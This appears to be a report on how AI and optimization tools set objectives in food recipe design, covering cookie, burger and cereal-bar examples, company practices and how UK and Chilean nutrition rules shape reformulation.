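The yoghurt's utility is a weighted sum in which every attribute has a weight of one quarter, so a one-point gain in creaminess exactly offsets a one-point loss in tanginess. Weights set such trade-offs even when they are equal and look neutral, and when goals conflict, the trade-offs determine which recipe scores highest. An example with three invented biscuits shows this, with each biscuit's total calculated as liking + w × nutrition, where w is the weight on nutrition.

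| Biscuit | Liking (1–9) | Nutrition (0–10) | Total, w = 0.2 | Total, w = 0.5 | Total, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butter | 8 | 2 | **8.4** | 9.0 | 10 |
| Oat | 7 | 5 | 8.0 | **9.5** | 12 |
| Bean | 5 | 8 | 6.6 | 9.0 | **13** |

The same biscuits appear in every column, and each ranks first in exactly one. A company that says its optimizer found "the best recipe" tells its customers little unless it also gives the weights.

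None of the three biscuits matches or beats another on both goals, so all three lie on the Pareto front, the set of options in which no goal can improve without another getting worse. A fourth biscuit with a liking of 6 and a nutrition score of 4 would not be on the front, because the oat biscuit scores higher on both. An optimizer can find the front, but to pick a recipe from it, someone has to decide how much liking to give up for a point of nutrition.

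Weighted sums can also miss good compromises. Suppose tasters gave the oat biscuit only 6 for liking. It would still be on the front, but no value of w would give it the highest total. The butter biscuit beats it whenever w is below two-thirds, and the bean biscuit beats it whenever w is above one-third. The company can still find the oat biscuit by using a constraint, such as asking for the most nutritious biscuit with a liking of at least 6.

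Gelbart, Snoek and Adams (2014), in *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints*, illustrate such problems with a cookie recipe. A company wants the lowest-calorie cookie that at least 95 percent of tasters like. Nobody knows in advance which recipes meet that condition, so the program needs a second model to estimate the probability that a recipe does. It can then multiply each recipe's expected improvement by that probability. The example seems to have stayed hypothetical, since Kochanski and colleagues knew of no experiments with it. Its objective also measures calories per cookie, so it doesn't account for how many cookies a person eats.

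### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search imitates breeding. A program starts with random recipes, scores them and discards the worst. It makes new recipes by combining the rest in pairs and changing a few amounts at random, then repeats the cycle, often for hundreds of generations.

The biscuit equation from the first section shows why combining recipes can help. A biscuit with 18 percent sugar and 24 percent butter has a predicted liking of 6.04, and one with 30 percent sugar and 18 percent butter has 6.52. A "child" recipe with the first biscuit's sugar and the second's butter, both 18 percent, has a predicted liking of 7.00, higher than either parent. A random change that lowers the butter to 17 percent raises this to 7.02, the highest possible at that sugar level.

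The method requires no equation and no smoothness, so it handles yes-or-no choices well, such as whether to include nuts. It also suits conflicting goals because the program holds many recipes at once. It can keep those that no other recipe beats on every goal, and favour those in sparsely covered parts of the front. A single run therefore gives the developer a range of compromises.

The drawback is that the program needs so many scores. A population of 100 recipes over 200 generations means 20,000 evaluations, which no tasting panel could supply, so the program has to rely on a forward model. A search that thorough will also turn up recipes that the model wrongly rates as good. With the Belgian beer model, for example, nothing would stop the program from choosing a beer that smells of nail polish. Developers can limit the damage by keeping the search within the range of the data and by tasting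 the recipes it selects.

### How a diffusion model writes a burger recipe

Diffusion models learn to produce new examples that resemble their training data. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence creates delicious, sustainable, and nutritious burgers* (February 2026), Tac, Gardner and Kuhl trained one on home burger recipes from Food.com. They merged similar ingredients (every cut of beef became "beef") and dropped the rare ones, which left 2,216 recipes with 146 different ingredients among them. They scaled each recipe to 500 calories.

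The model first chooses ingredients, treating a recipe as a list of 146 yes-or-no entries. During training, the program flips a few entries at random at each step until the whole list is random, and a neural network learns to reverse the steps. To make a new recipe, the program starts from a random list and applies the learned reversal. Because the network has learned which ingredients go together, the result resembles the ingredient list of a burger.

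A second network then sets the weight of each chosen ingredient. It learns from recipes after the program adds random noise to their ingredient weights. Given noisy weights, the network estimates which direction of change would make them more typical of burgers with those ingredients. To create a recipe, the program starts with random weights and moves them in that direction in small steps, adding a little less noise each time. Tac and Kuhl (2026) show in *Generative AI for material design* that the equations for this process belong to the same family as those engineers use for drift and diffusion in physical systems.

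Each ingredient's frequency in the generated recipes was within one percentage point of its frequency in the training data. The model was less accurate at predicting ingredient amounts. On recipes it had not seen, its predictions were off by an average of 102 grams, nearly the weight of a patty.

Tac and colleagues use "palatability" to mean popularity, or how often a recipe appears in the model's output. The training data did not record whether anyone liked a burger. Cooks tend to repeat recipes that taste good, but they also repeat ones that are cheap, traditional or made from ingredients they already have.

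The goals came in only after the model had generated its recipes. The team drew a million samples and selected from them:

- For the "delicious" burgers, it took the most frequent recipe that differed from the training recipes in at least three ingredients, and then the most frequent one that differed in at least six.
- For the "sustainable" burgers, it sorted the samples by environmental impact and took a frequent mushroom recipe, and then a frequent one with both beef and mushroom.
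- For the "nutritious" burger, it took the most frequent recipe in the top 5 percent on the Healthy Eating Index, which grades food from 0 to 100 by its fit with US dietary guidelines.

The method filters ordinary burgers, so it can find only recipes that appear among a million samples from home cooking. It also doesn't map the Pareto front, although the samples would allow that.

The team reports that the model rediscovered the Big Mac, which was not in the training set. The official recipe is secret, so the researchers merged four imitation recipes from the internet. The model needed an average of 7.3 million samples to produce a match, defined as the right ingredients in amounts within a factor of two of the merged recipe. This is far better than chance, but it mostly shows that the Big Mac is a fairly typical burger.

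### The February tasting

An executive chef worked out how to cook the five generated burgers, and other chefs prepared them. The team bought the Big Macs. In a San Francisco restaurant, 101 people tasted all six burgers blind and rated them from 1 to 7. In the table, "similar" means the score did not differ significantly from the Big Mac's.

| Burger | Overall liking | Flavour | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
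| Big Mac | 5.3 | 5.4 | Healthy Eating Index 33.71; environmental impact 0.93 |
| Delicious 1 | similar | 5.8 | 40% called it fatty, against 12% for the Big Mac |
| Delicious 2 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 47% called it smoky, against 4% |
| Sustainable 1 (mushroom) | 4.8 | 5.0 | Environmental impact 0.06 |
| Sustainable 2 (beef and mushroom) | similar | similar | Environmental impact 1.02 |
| Nutritious (bean) | 3.8 | 4.0 | Healthy Eating Index 63.12 |

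The delicious burgers' 0.4-point lead over the Big Mac is barely statistically significant. The team compared five burgers with the Big Mac on three scores each and did not correct for multiple comparisons. The Big Macs may also have scored lower because they were carried in from elsewhere, while the other burgers were fresh from the kitchen. It is safer to conclude that the two burgers were about as good as a Big Mac, which is still impressive for recipes from a model that had no tasting data.

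The bean burger's deficit of 1.5 points is much too large to be due to chance. Half the tasters called it dry and 43 percent called it bland, compared with 18 and 21 percent for the Big Mac. These scores contradict Tac and colleagues' claim that the model can optimize nutrition "while maintaining sensory acceptance". But the result doesn't prove that a nutritious burger has to taste worse. The team chose the most common recipe among the most nutritious 5 percent of samples without predicting how much people would like it, and a better-tasting recipe may have been in the same group.

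More people also found the first delicious burger meaty (67 percent against 42) and moist (60 percent against 32). The team had asked for a common combination of ingredients with a few changes and got a burger that tasted fattier, which nobody had requested. One burger does not establish a pattern, but nothing in the selection rule penalized a fattier taste.

The bean burger had about a sixth of the Big Mac's environmental impact. The mushroom burger had an even lower impact and people liked it more, so the bean burger can be on the Pareto front only because of its nutrition. A recipe's advantage on one goal can't keep it on the front if the designer leaves that goal out.

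In a July 2026 review, Tac and Kuhl describe some of these results more favourably than the measurements allow. They write that consumer acceptance of the mushroom burger was comparable to that of the Big Mac, but tasters scored it significantly lower on liking, flavour and texture. They also write that both sustainable burgers cut environmental impact roughly tenfold. The mushroom burger cut it by more than that, but the blend's impact was slightly higher than the Big Mac's.

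### The plant-based burgers

Tac and Kuhl's follow-up, published in October 2026, is the restaurant survey that supplied the liking equations in the previous section. They added 469 plant-based recipes to the training data and generated six new burgers. The mushroom burger scored 5.3 for overall liking, the same as the Big Mac, with less than a third of its environmental impact. The chickpea burger scored 4.6, the lentil burger 4.3, the sweet oat burger 4.0 and the savoury oat burger 3.1. Apart from the mushroom burger, most had about a tenth of the Big Mac's impact.

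The mushroom result is the best in this line of work, but a chef contributed to it. The chef adjusted the quantities, which were the weak point of the first model, and added salt to taste because the generated lists left it out. The Big Mac's score of 5.3 came from the February study. No one in the new survey ate a Big Mac, so the tied scores came from two different groups of people. Tac and Kuhl acknowledge both the chef's role and the use of scores from the earlier study.

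"Plant-based" is also a loose description, since the mushroom burger contains 53 grams of provolone and the chickpea burger contains cheddar and egg. These are the only two of the six burgers with cheese, and people liked them best. With six burgers that could be a coincidence, but the cheese is at least as good an explanation as the model's ability to formulate mushroom recipes. The study did not score the burgers for nutrition.

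### Seven objectives

The July review also lists seven objectives a food designer might optimize, with food safety as a constraint: nutrition, flavour and taste, texture, shelf life and packaging, sustainability, manufacturability, and cost.

None of the seven objectives measures how much people eat. The nutrition objective is based on what is in the food. In the burger study, the Healthy Eating Index applied to a 500-calorie serving, so the bean burger would score 63.12 whether a customer left half of it or ordered a second. A company could find the entire Pareto front for these objectives and still not know which of its recipes people overeat.

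How much people eat is fairly easy to observe, but the team running the Google trial gave Vizier only the tasters' ratings. On the first day, some of the cookies ran out and the team worried about how many certain tasters were eating, so it began cutting the cookies in half. Kochanski and colleagues estimate from the leftovers that each taster then ate about 13 halves per session. People were sampling a dozen recipes at a time, so the figure is weak evidence about any one of them.

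## What food companies ask their systems to optimize

Food companies mostly describe their systems in interviews and sales material, whereas Google's staff published their cookie trials in detail. The companies usually name their goals without saying how much weight each one gets, so outsiders cannot tell how much taste a company would give up to save a cent.

### Mondelēz's biscuit tool

Mondelēz International, which makes Oreo, Chips Ahoy and Cadbury chocolate, has said more than most food companies about how it uses AI. It began exploring AI for recipes in 2019 with three trials. Joe Manton, its head of digital research, described them to Best in *AI doesn’t replace. It augments*. The first two, one with plenty of past data and one with very little, went well enough to continue. The third, on chewing gum, whose flavour and texture change as people chew, failed for lack of data.

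Developers start by choosing the attributes consumers care about. Gizmodo's *Oreo Maker Says It’s Using AI to Create New Snacks*, quoting the Wall Street Journal, lists flavours such as "buttery" and "in-mouth saltiness", aromas such as "burnt", and visual details such as roundness and the number of chocolate chips. The tool also accounts for ingredient cost, environmental impact and nutritional profile. According to Fast Company Middle East's *Oreo maker is using AI to develop new snack flavors*, developers enter their cost and nutrition targets at the start, along with constraints such as "gluten-free". The program generates recipes, and developers make samples for people to taste. The program then uses the feedback to suggest new recipes, until the team approves one or drops the project.

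Mondelēz seems to want its program to match a described taste. *Oreo maker Mondelez uses AI to create new snack flavors* (Inquirer Tech, 2025) quotes Kevin Wallenstein, who manages digital research for the company's biscuits, as saying, "We’re not stopping iterating until it tastes like X." That resembles the yoghurt project, where the program minimized the distance from target scores. But Mondelēz also told ConfectioneryNews that the tool works out how a formula affects "sensory attributes and appeal" (*How Mondelēz International is using AI to maximise product innovation*, 2025). So it probably models liking too, though the company has not said whether the program maximizes liking or just reports it.

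By early 2025 Mondelēz had used the tool in more than 70 projects, including a gluten-free Golden Oreo and a change to the Chips Ahoy recipe. ConfectioneryNews counts 70 new products, which is probably too many, since some projects revised existing ones. The company says the tool makes development two to five times faster. Developers apparently skip it when they are changing fewer than three or four ingredients.

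Manton says developers used to find a recipe that consumers liked, work out its price, and rework it if it was too expensive. With AI, the company can "bring cost in very early".

### The baking-soda cookies

Cost also led to the tool's best-known mistake, according to Wallenstein. Early versions proposed cookies with a great deal of baking soda because it is very cheap. But Isabelle Bousquette, who covered the project for the Wall Street Journal, told McCarty Carino (2025) in *Artificial ingredient* that the company had perhaps not given the tool enough data, so it "didn’t really understand what a cookie was".

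Both explanations can be true at once. Mondelēz has not published its equations, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose the program maximizes predicted liking minus the cost of the dough in dollars per kilogram. Baking soda costs $0.50 a kilogram, and the other ingredients average $2.00. Every recipe in the company's files has about 1 percent baking soda, so the model, like the one for Belgian beer, has no data on recipes with too much. It predicts a liking score of 7 however much baking soda the recipe contains.

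| Baking soda | Cost per kg | Predicted liking | Predicted total | Actual liking | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.99 | 7 | 5.01 | 7 | 5.01 |
| 50% | $1.25 | 7 | **5.75** | 1 | −0.25 |

The program picks the cookie that is half baking soda. Without a cost term, adding baking soda would not have raised the predicted total score, and with a good taste model, that score would have been far lower.

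Some constraints would not have prevented this kind of failure, although people often describe it as a missing constraint. A rule that predicted liking must be at least 6 would let both cookies through, because the prediction is wrong. A cap of 1.5 percent on baking soda would work, since the program can read that amount directly from the recipe. It would also work to add scores for a few horrible cookies, the kind of prototype that Moskowitz's clients resented paying for.

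Mondelēz spent several years training the tool on its own products, and it still has people taste the recipes. *The newest cookie ingredient*, a summary from the American manufacturers' association NAM, adds that developers work with "brand stewards", who make sure each snack still meets its basic requirements.

These checks work well against baking soda because anyone can taste it in one bite. They would work less well against a cheaper fat that tastes the same but is worse for the heart, or a softer texture that makes it easy to finish the packet. A nutrition target could address the fat, but the company would have to measure how much people eat to detect the effect of the texture.

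### NotCo and the copying of foods

NotCo, a company founded in Chile, makes plant-based foods and sells other manufacturers access to its AI system, Giuseppe. Its patent filings describe an objective more precisely than interviews do. *Systems and Methods to Mimic Target Food Items Using Artificial Intelligence* (Muchnick, Pichara and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that learns to match the features of a target food, such as an animal product, with a combination of other ingredients. A later filing, *Latent Space Method of Generating Food Formulas* (2022), describes a generator that also learns from recipes and scores each formula.

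As with the salt in the yoghurt, any gain in health is a side effect unless the developer adds nutrition to the objective.

Food Processing's *Big and Small AI Aids Product Development* (2025) describes how developers use NotCo's system to formulate a brownie without cocoa, which had become very expensive. Developers first describe what defines a brownie and enter a traditional recipe. An optimizer then searches 500 ingredients, taking price into account, and returns five formulas. The team makes and tastes all five, enters the results and gets five more. NotCo's staff expect to need about 15 trials, while a team without the system might need 100.

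Kraft Heinz formed a joint venture with NotCo in 2022 to make plant-based versions of its brands. Their macaroni and cheese took eight to ten months, and they say it would otherwise have taken 24. NotCo's tasks for the ice cream company Magnum are to analyse calories, explore plant-based recipes and manage the rising cost of commodities, according to FoodBev.

In Green Queen's *NotCo’s AI is Revolutionising the Food Industry*, NotCo co-founder Karim Pichara names Mars, Mondelēz, Nestlé and Kraft Heinz among the companies it works with, and says that such large clients usually need better nutrition labels and more cost-efficient formulas. Pichara has a commercial interest in how he describes this work, but he also sees the clients' briefs. His account suggests that NotCo's work for other companies is less about finding the most delicious food than its publicity might imply.

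### PepsiCo, Nestlé and Unilever

The other large manufacturers talk mainly about speed and growth. A PepsiCo executive told Fortune (2024) that she was "not in a rush to drive cost optimization" from generative AI, and the company described its aims as efficiency and growth. FoodNavigator's *PepsiCo, Danone & Nestlé* (2026) reported that those three companies and Unilever were using AI to anticipate demand and foresee problems. In one example from formulation, reported in FoodIngredientsFirst's *AI enters the food lab*, Unilever simulated combinations of ingredients for a Knorr cooking paste before making any, and says this halved the development time.

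Speed is a goal for the research department, but it doesn't determine what the recipe should achieve. A company could halve the development time of either a lentil soup or a fudge bar. None of these three companies has given a list of recipe targets as specific as Mondelēz's.

### Flavour houses and software for smaller firms

Flavour houses develop the flavourings that manufacturers put in their products. One of the largest, IFF, announced a patent in September 2026 for a method that links ingredients to brain activity. IFF's researchers say in *Mood by Design* (2026) that they scan people's brains as they experience a flavour, look for patterns associated with particular emotional or cognitive benefits, and use the results to predict what other ingredients will do. "We’re not using this tool just to validate. We’re using it to design," says Kevin Kantono, one of the researchers. A client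 might ask for a drink that makes people feel comforted.

IFF gives no accuracy figures, so it is hard to say how well this works. The stated objective is a feeling, and IFF does not discuss in the announcement how much people eat or drink. A comforting flavour could leave people satisfied with one cup or lead them to drink a second, and a brain scan taken during a sip would not show which.

Ingredient suppliers have more familiar goals, such as cutting sugar. Ingredion told Just Food that AI had helped it develop stevia-based recipes with up to 50 percent less. Sometimes the goal is to lower tariff costs. IFT's *Artificial Intelligence Tools Get Smarter* describes a drinks company whose sweetener, monk fruit from China, had become 25 percent more expensive because of tariffs. A program from the consultancy AlixPartners recommended stevia from India, which carried a 10 percent tariff, and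 suggested ways to hide its aftertaste.

Companies that cannot build their own systems can buy software with similar targets:

| Supplier | What the software is meant to achieve | Source |
|---|---|---|
| TraceGains | Formulas that account for cost, nutrition, allergens, sourcing, label claims and regulation | FoodIngredientsFirst |
| FlavorMind | A nutrition target, ingredient swaps or lower cost without loss of flavour | Food Processing |
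| BCD iLabs | Better taste and texture within cost and legal limits, in fewer experiments | Food Processing |
| Tastewise | Recipes with good predicted taste, texture and consumer appeal | IFT |

FlavorMind's objective changed from job to job in its work for one smoothie seller. The client first wanted less sugar, so the program replaced some mango purée with coconut water, then added lime or lemon juice because the drink tasted dull. The client also kept throwing away spoiled spinach, so the program looked for smoothies that would use the spinach before it went bad.

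Turing Labs, an American start-up, gives its software a broader task. Its chief executive, Manmit Shrimali, gives the example of a client that wants to "win back share from private label in pasta sauce". To meet this commercial objective, Turing's AI agents consider the product, price, packaging and claims, and the best formula is one part of their answer.

### How many companies use AI

In early 2026, Turing Labs also surveyed 290 senior research leaders at American and European food and drink manufacturers with at least 1,000 employees. AgFunderNews' *AI is everywhere in CPG R&D. But is it moving the needle?* (CPG stands for consumer packaged goods) reports that 91 percent were "either using AI routinely or actively piloting/scaling it", but only 19 percent had built it into routine work. Shrimali says most of the activity is generating ideas, doing basic research and summarizing documents.

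Bambridge-Sutton (2026), in *AI is taking over R&D*, makes a stronger claim, that around 90 percent of research leaders use AI "routinely", and credits the consultancy Bright Green Partners. The consultancy may well be using the same survey, because it also says that nearly three-quarters of leaders have seen rivals get products to market first, which is close to Turing Labs' figure of 70 percent. If so, someone dropped the mention of pilots, which made the claim several times too strong.

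Other figures suggest that routine use is uncommon. BCG found in 2026 that 11 percent of consumer goods companies had scaled up AI for taking products from idea to market. In Turing Labs' survey, companies never implemented 20 percent of AI projects, abandoned another 14 percent, and got little or no business benefit from a further 24 percent. Turing Labs benefits from these results because it sells an alternative to building such tools in-house, but food companies themselves also play down AI's role, according to PYMNTS's *Food Companies Say AI Plays Only Limited Role in Products* from February 2026. Shrimali thinks the larger gains so far are in marketing. ARY News' *Oreo-maker Mondelez to use new generative AI tool to slash marketing costs* reports that Mondelēz has put more than $40 million into a tool for making advertisements.

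Research departments in the survey planned to spend most of the coming year maintaining and improving existing products. More than half of new products need reformulation within 12 months, which Turing Labs attributes to pressure on margins or the availability of ingredients. A common task for these systems is therefore probably to cut the cost of a recipe without making people like it less, as Moskowitz's firm did for Cherry Vanilla Dr Pepper.

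### Customers who take GLP-1 drugs

GLP-1 drugs, such as semaglutide, imitate a gut hormone and reduce appetite, which creates a problem for food companies. If a customer eats 20 percent fewer calories, a company has to earn 25 percent more per calorie to keep its revenue from that customer the same, unless it takes sales from a competitor.

In 2024, Nestlé announced Vital Pursuit, a range of frozen meals in the United States for people taking drugs that reduce appetite. It promoted the meals as high in protein and a good source of fibre, with portions to suit a smaller appetite. Nestlé accepted that these people would eat less and offered them different food, which is also a way to keep them as customers.

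Mondelēz has been less specific about GLP-1 drugs. *Mondelēz reveals the trends shaping the future of confectionery and snacking* (Eastlake, 2026) reports that the company counts them among the forces that will shape the next decade of snacking. Its research chief, Norberto Chaclin, discussed growth in a second interview, *Mondelēz vision for the future of confectionery and snacking* (Eastlake, 2026). The company's own survey found that people snack more than 3.5 times a day on average, and Mondelēz sees this as an opportunity to make products for particular activities and times of day. That is a plan to sell more snacks, but Chaclin was talking about consumers in general, so it is not evidence that the company wants people on GLP-1 drugs to eat more.

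Shrimali complains that drug companies are "beating" the food industry on GLP-1s because food manufacturers spend so much of their research defending old products. In these statements, neither Shrimali, Mondelēz nor Nestlé describes a formulation model that uses the appetite or intake of people on the drugs as a target.

### What companies keep private

The targets documented in these patents, interviews and surveys are taste, appeal, cost, nutrition, environmental impact, resemblance to another food, mood and market share. None of the sources shows a company training a model to raise the amount people eat. The closest to an intake goal is a statement by the ingredient company Cargill that its sensory scientists "design foods people choose again (and again)". But people can choose a food often without eating much of it, and Cargill was describing its scientists' work rather than the objective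 of a model.

Many food companies would have the data to train a model on repeat purchases. A manufacturer with access to loyalty-card records can see which recipes people buy again and how soon. A model trained on those records could favour foods that people finish quickly, even if nobody at the company had set out to make them eat more. This is an inference about what is possible. No public document shows a company doing it with recipes, but that is weak evidence that no such model exists, because companies reveal so little.

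Companies have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy. Hyslop (2026), in *Who owns the recipe when AI does the inventing?*, explains that patent and copyright law fit AI-assisted recipes poorly, so keeping the recipe secret matters more. Ewa Granosik of Bright Green Partners told Bambridge-Sutton that companies increasingly keep formulas, test results and trade secrets away from outside AI tools. This protects them from competitors and software suppliers, but it also keeps the information from nutrition researchers.

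Shoppers know even less, since Mondelēz rarely says which products it developed with its tool and prefers that people think about the taste. NotCo says many of its projects for other brands do not carry its name (*NotCo opens access to its game-changing AI technology to speed product innovation*, FoodNavigator-LATAM, 2025). *AI goes mainstream in food and beverage in 2025* (BeverageDaily, 2025) reports a survey of British and American consumers in which 83 percent said companies should disclose when they use AI to create products.

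A label reading "developed with AI" would tell people almost nothing, because the same software can take sugar out of a smoothie or butter out of a biscuit. To judge a system, an outsider would need its objective and weights, its constraints, the data behind its predictions and the recipes the company rejected. Lawsuits may eventually make some of these records public. Until then, a researcher can analyse a biscuit and measure how much of it people eat, but cannot tell whether the company intended that result, knew about it or never checked.

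## Nutrition scores as reformulation targets

Governments publish nutrition scores that a formulation program could use as targets. In the UK, one such score determines whether a company may advertise certain kinds of food on television before 9 p.m., and whether a large shop may display them at the end of an aisle. A company whose product fails has a reason to change the recipe until it passes, and a search program can find the smallest change needed.

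### How the UK score works

The Department of Health's *Nutrient Profiling Technical Guidance* (2011) sets out the scoring model that British law still uses. A food gains points for energy, saturated fat, sugar and sodium, and loses points for protein, fibre and fruit. All amounts are per 100 grams.

| Component | One point for about every | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 335 kJ (80 kcal) | +10 |
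| Saturated fat | 1 g | +10 |
| Sugar | 4.5 g | +10 |
| Sodium | 90 mg | +10 |
| Protein | 1.6 g | −5 |
| Fibre | 0.9 g | −5 |
| Fruit, vegetables and nuts | 1 point above 40%, 2 above 60%, 5 above 80% | −5 |

A food with 11 or more points from the first four rows gets no credit for protein, unless more than 80 percent of it is fruit, vegetables or nuts. Foods that score 4 or more and drinks that score 1 or more count as "less healthy". Nutri-Score's grades come from the same kind of subtraction.

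### Moving a cereal bar across the line

One of the Department of Health's worked examples is a 40-gram fruit and nut cereal bar. It scores 6, so the advertising rules apply to it. The right-hand columns of the table show a small change that would exempt it.

| Per 100 g | Original | Points | Changed | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 1,504 kJ | 4 | 1,504 kJ | 4 |
| Saturated fat | 1.4 g | 1 | 1.0 g | 0 |
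| Sugar | 35.7 g | 7 | 31.0 g | 6 |
| Sodium | 0 mg | 0 | 0 mg | 0 |
| Fruit, vegetables and nuts | 46% | −1 | 46% | −1 |
| Fibre | 4.8 g | −5 | 4.8 g | −5 |
| Protein | 4.3 g | not counted | 4.3 g | −2 |
| **Score** | | **6** | | **2** |

The change directly removes only two points, one for saturated fat and one for sugar. But this lowers the bar's total for the first four components from 12 to 10, so its protein starts to count, and the score drops by four. Reducing sugar alone would require a cut almost twice as large, to 27 grams. The cost depends on ingredient prices, but the two small cuts are probably the cheapest way to cross the threshold.

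Whether the bar is healthier depends on what replaces the sugar. Suppose the company uses maltodextrin, a powder made from starch, and also swaps a little palm fat for sunflower oil. Maltodextrin hardly counts as sugar on a label, but it has as many calories as sugar and the body quickly breaks it down to glucose. These changes put the bar in a different legal category but improve it very little. Each bar has 1.9 grams less sugar (under half a teaspoon), 0.2 grams less saturated fat and the same 144 calories.

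A program that minimizes cost would go further, because a score of 2 leaves one point to spare. It could cut the fibre from 4.8 to 3.8 grams, or drop the dried fruit entirely if other ingredients kept the sugar, fibre and protein unchanged. Either change would raise the score to 3, which still passes.

The British government published a stricter version of the model in January 2026. It counts "free sugars", which include added sugar, honey, syrup and the sugar in juice and purée, but not the sugar in whole or dried fruit. *Nutrient profiling model 2018* (2026) assigns one point for about every 0.9 grams of free sugars and up to 10 points for fibre. A cereal bar in the accompanying worked examples scores 12, mostly because of its 28 grams of free sugars.

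A small trim would not be enough for that bar to pass, so the new version is harder to satisfy. Its own weakness is that the points for free sugars stop at 10, which a food reaches just above 9.3 grams, so cutting the bar's sugar from 28 grams to 10 would earn nothing. The bar could keep all 28 grams and still pass if the company reduced the salt from 0.49 to 0.2 grams and the saturated fat from 1.1 to 0.9, raised the dried pineapple from 7 to about 21 percent in place of oats, and added extracted fibre until the total fibre exceeded 6 grams. (The guidance counts extracted fibre if scientific evidence shows that it benefits the body.) The reformulated bar would have more fibre and less salt than the original, both improvements, but also more total sugar.

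### Three recipes from an optimizer

Composition scores look better when compared with a search that has no nutrition target. Tagkopoulos and colleagues ran their taste model in reverse on three foods, using an evolutionary search to find the ingredient amounts whose predicted tastes came closest to a target. The search set limits on each ingredient, and its objective covered only five tastes.

| Food and aim | Main changes in the recipe | Predicted taste (0–100) |
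|---|---|---|
| Pea soup, less salty | Salt 1% → 0; peas 24% → 2%; pork up 18 percentage points; oil up 23 | Saltiness 30.5 → 25.5 |
| Chocolate-hazelnut spread, less sugar | Sugar 50% → 36%; oil 18% → 10%; hazelnuts 13% → 23%; milk 9% → 20% | Sweetness 66.9 → 53.7; bitterness 5.0 → 6.9 |
| Ketchup, more umami and less sweet | Tomato 60% → 76%; sugar 15% → 10%; no water or starch | Umami 17.3 → 20.3; sweetness 28.1 → 25.1 |

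The pea soup has almost no peas left. Oil has about 9 calories per gram, so the extra oil alone adds about 210 calories per 100 grams of soup, or 630 in a 300-gram bowl. Removing the peas cuts at most 75 calories per 100 grams, and the added pork offsets some of that reduction. The recipe still fits the search's objective, because pork and oil taste less salty than salt and the objective had no penalty for calories.

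Even the predicted taste is doubtful. The model predicts that the soup will keep five-sixths of its saltiness after losing all its added salt. That seems unlikely unless the pork is cured, and cured pork would put back much of the sodium.

Under the UK model, removing the salt would lower the soup's score by four or five points. The oil would add two or three points for energy and, if it were sunflower oil, another two or three for saturated fat. These changes roughly cancel out, even before counting the fibre lost with the peas. Requiring the program to improve the nutrient score as well as the saltiness would therefore have ruled out this recipe, as would requiring a minimum amount of peas.

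The other two recipes look like real improvements. The spread has less sugar and oil and more nuts, with about the same calories or slightly fewer. It would also taste noticeably less sweet, and hazelnuts cost more than sugar, so including cost in the objective might produce a different recipe. The main changes to the ketchup are more tomato and less sugar, although its saltiness doesn't change. Tagkopoulos and colleagues give its sugar cap as 5 percent, but the reported recipe contains 10 percent, so one of the two figures must be wrong.

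Improving the ketchup's taste also made it healthier because tomato supplies umami. The spread was formulated under a cap on sugar and what the paper calls realistic limits on the other ingredients.

### Chile's warning labels

Since mid-2016, Chile has required packaged foods to carry a black "high in" octagon for each limit they exceed on sugar, sodium, saturated fat or calories. The law covers products with added sugar, sodium or saturated fat. It bans selling labelled products in schools and restricts marketing them to children. Each limit applies separately, so a company cannot offset sugar by adding fibre. Both versions of the British cereal bar would carry the same two octagons, for sugar and calories.

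The limits became tighter in three steps. *The Food Supply Prior to the Implementation of the Chilean Law* lists the first and last of them for solid foods, per 100 grams:

| | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar | 22.5 g | 10 g |
| Sodium | 800 mg | 400 mg |
| Saturated fat | 6 g | 4 g |
| Energy | 350 kcal | 275 kcal |

Companies reacted quickly. According to *Changes in the amount of nutrient of packaged foods and beverages*, the share of products over at least one limit fell from 51 to 44 percent in less than a year. The share over the sugar limit fell in six of 16 food groups, compared with five for sodium, two for calories and one for saturated fat. In most of the groups that improved, products moved to just below the limit.

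This bunching is expected if companies treat the limit as a constraint. The biscuit in the first section ended up at exactly 18 percent sugar for the same reason. Bunching can happen without an optimizer, and nothing suggests that Chilean companies used one.

How many products companies reformulated depended on how easily they could replace the sugar. Barahona, Otero and colleagues (2025), in *Food Labeling Policies*, compared recipes from before and after the law. Companies changed practically every yoghurt over the limits, but only 5 percent of labelled cookies. Cheap sweeteners can imitate the taste of sugar in yoghurt and juice, but a cookie also needs sugar for bulk and may crumble without it. Companies were also more likely to reformulate products that were only slightly over the limits. When the limits tightened, they reformulated products in the easy categories again, to just below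 the new limits.

Barahona and colleagues also followed shoppers at Walmart, which accounts for more than 40 percent of Chile's supermarket sales. After the law, sugar per dollar spent fell from 27.3 to 24.9 grams, or 9 percent, and calories per dollar fell from 488 to 457, or 6 percent. Part of this came from new recipes and part from people choosing different products within a category, such as another cereal. In an earlier study, *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023) found that people switched mostly away from products they had wrongly believed to be healthy.

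These comparisons over time cover one retail chain and end in March 2018, before the stricter limits, but other work is consistent with them. *The estimated impact of mandatory front-of-pack nutrition labelling policies on adult obesity* uses a figure of 8.3 percent (95 percent confidence interval 5.0 to 11.6) for the fall in calories purchased in Chile, and notes that the marketing restrictions may account for some of the fall. The law as a whole very probably reduced the calories people bought, even though few foods crossed the calorie limit.

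### The soft drinks levy

The UK has taxed sugary soft drinks since 2018. The maker or importer currently pays 19.4 pence per litre for a drink with 5 to 8 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres and 25.9 pence for one with more. Drinks with less than 5 grams are not taxed. The Institute for Fiscal Studies analysed household purchases in *Soft Drinks Bottling Line* and found that drinks with between 4.5 and 5 grams of sugar rose from 2 percent of the litres people bought before the tax to 10 percent afterwards.

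The levy also reduced sugar by a useful amount. IFS cites an estimate that people bought 18 fewer calories per day in soft drinks, and that reformulation accounts for about 80 percent of this. So reformulation removed roughly 14 calories a day without requiring people to change what they bought. Diet drinks also grew from 62 to 74 percent of the litres sold.

In January 2028 the government will lower the threshold to 4.5 grams and extend the levy to sweetened milk drinks. IFS expects the two changes together to reduce intake by only 0.3 calories per person per day. One reason is that a maker can avoid the tax with a small cut, such as from 4.9 to 4.4 grams, which removes about a tenth of a drink's sugar. If the maker instead kept the recipe and raised the price, and more than a tenth of sales moved to sugar-free drinks, sugar consumption would fall further than it does with the reformulation.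 When the threshold is close to the products' existing sugar levels, more reformulation can therefore mean a smaller fall in sugar consumption.

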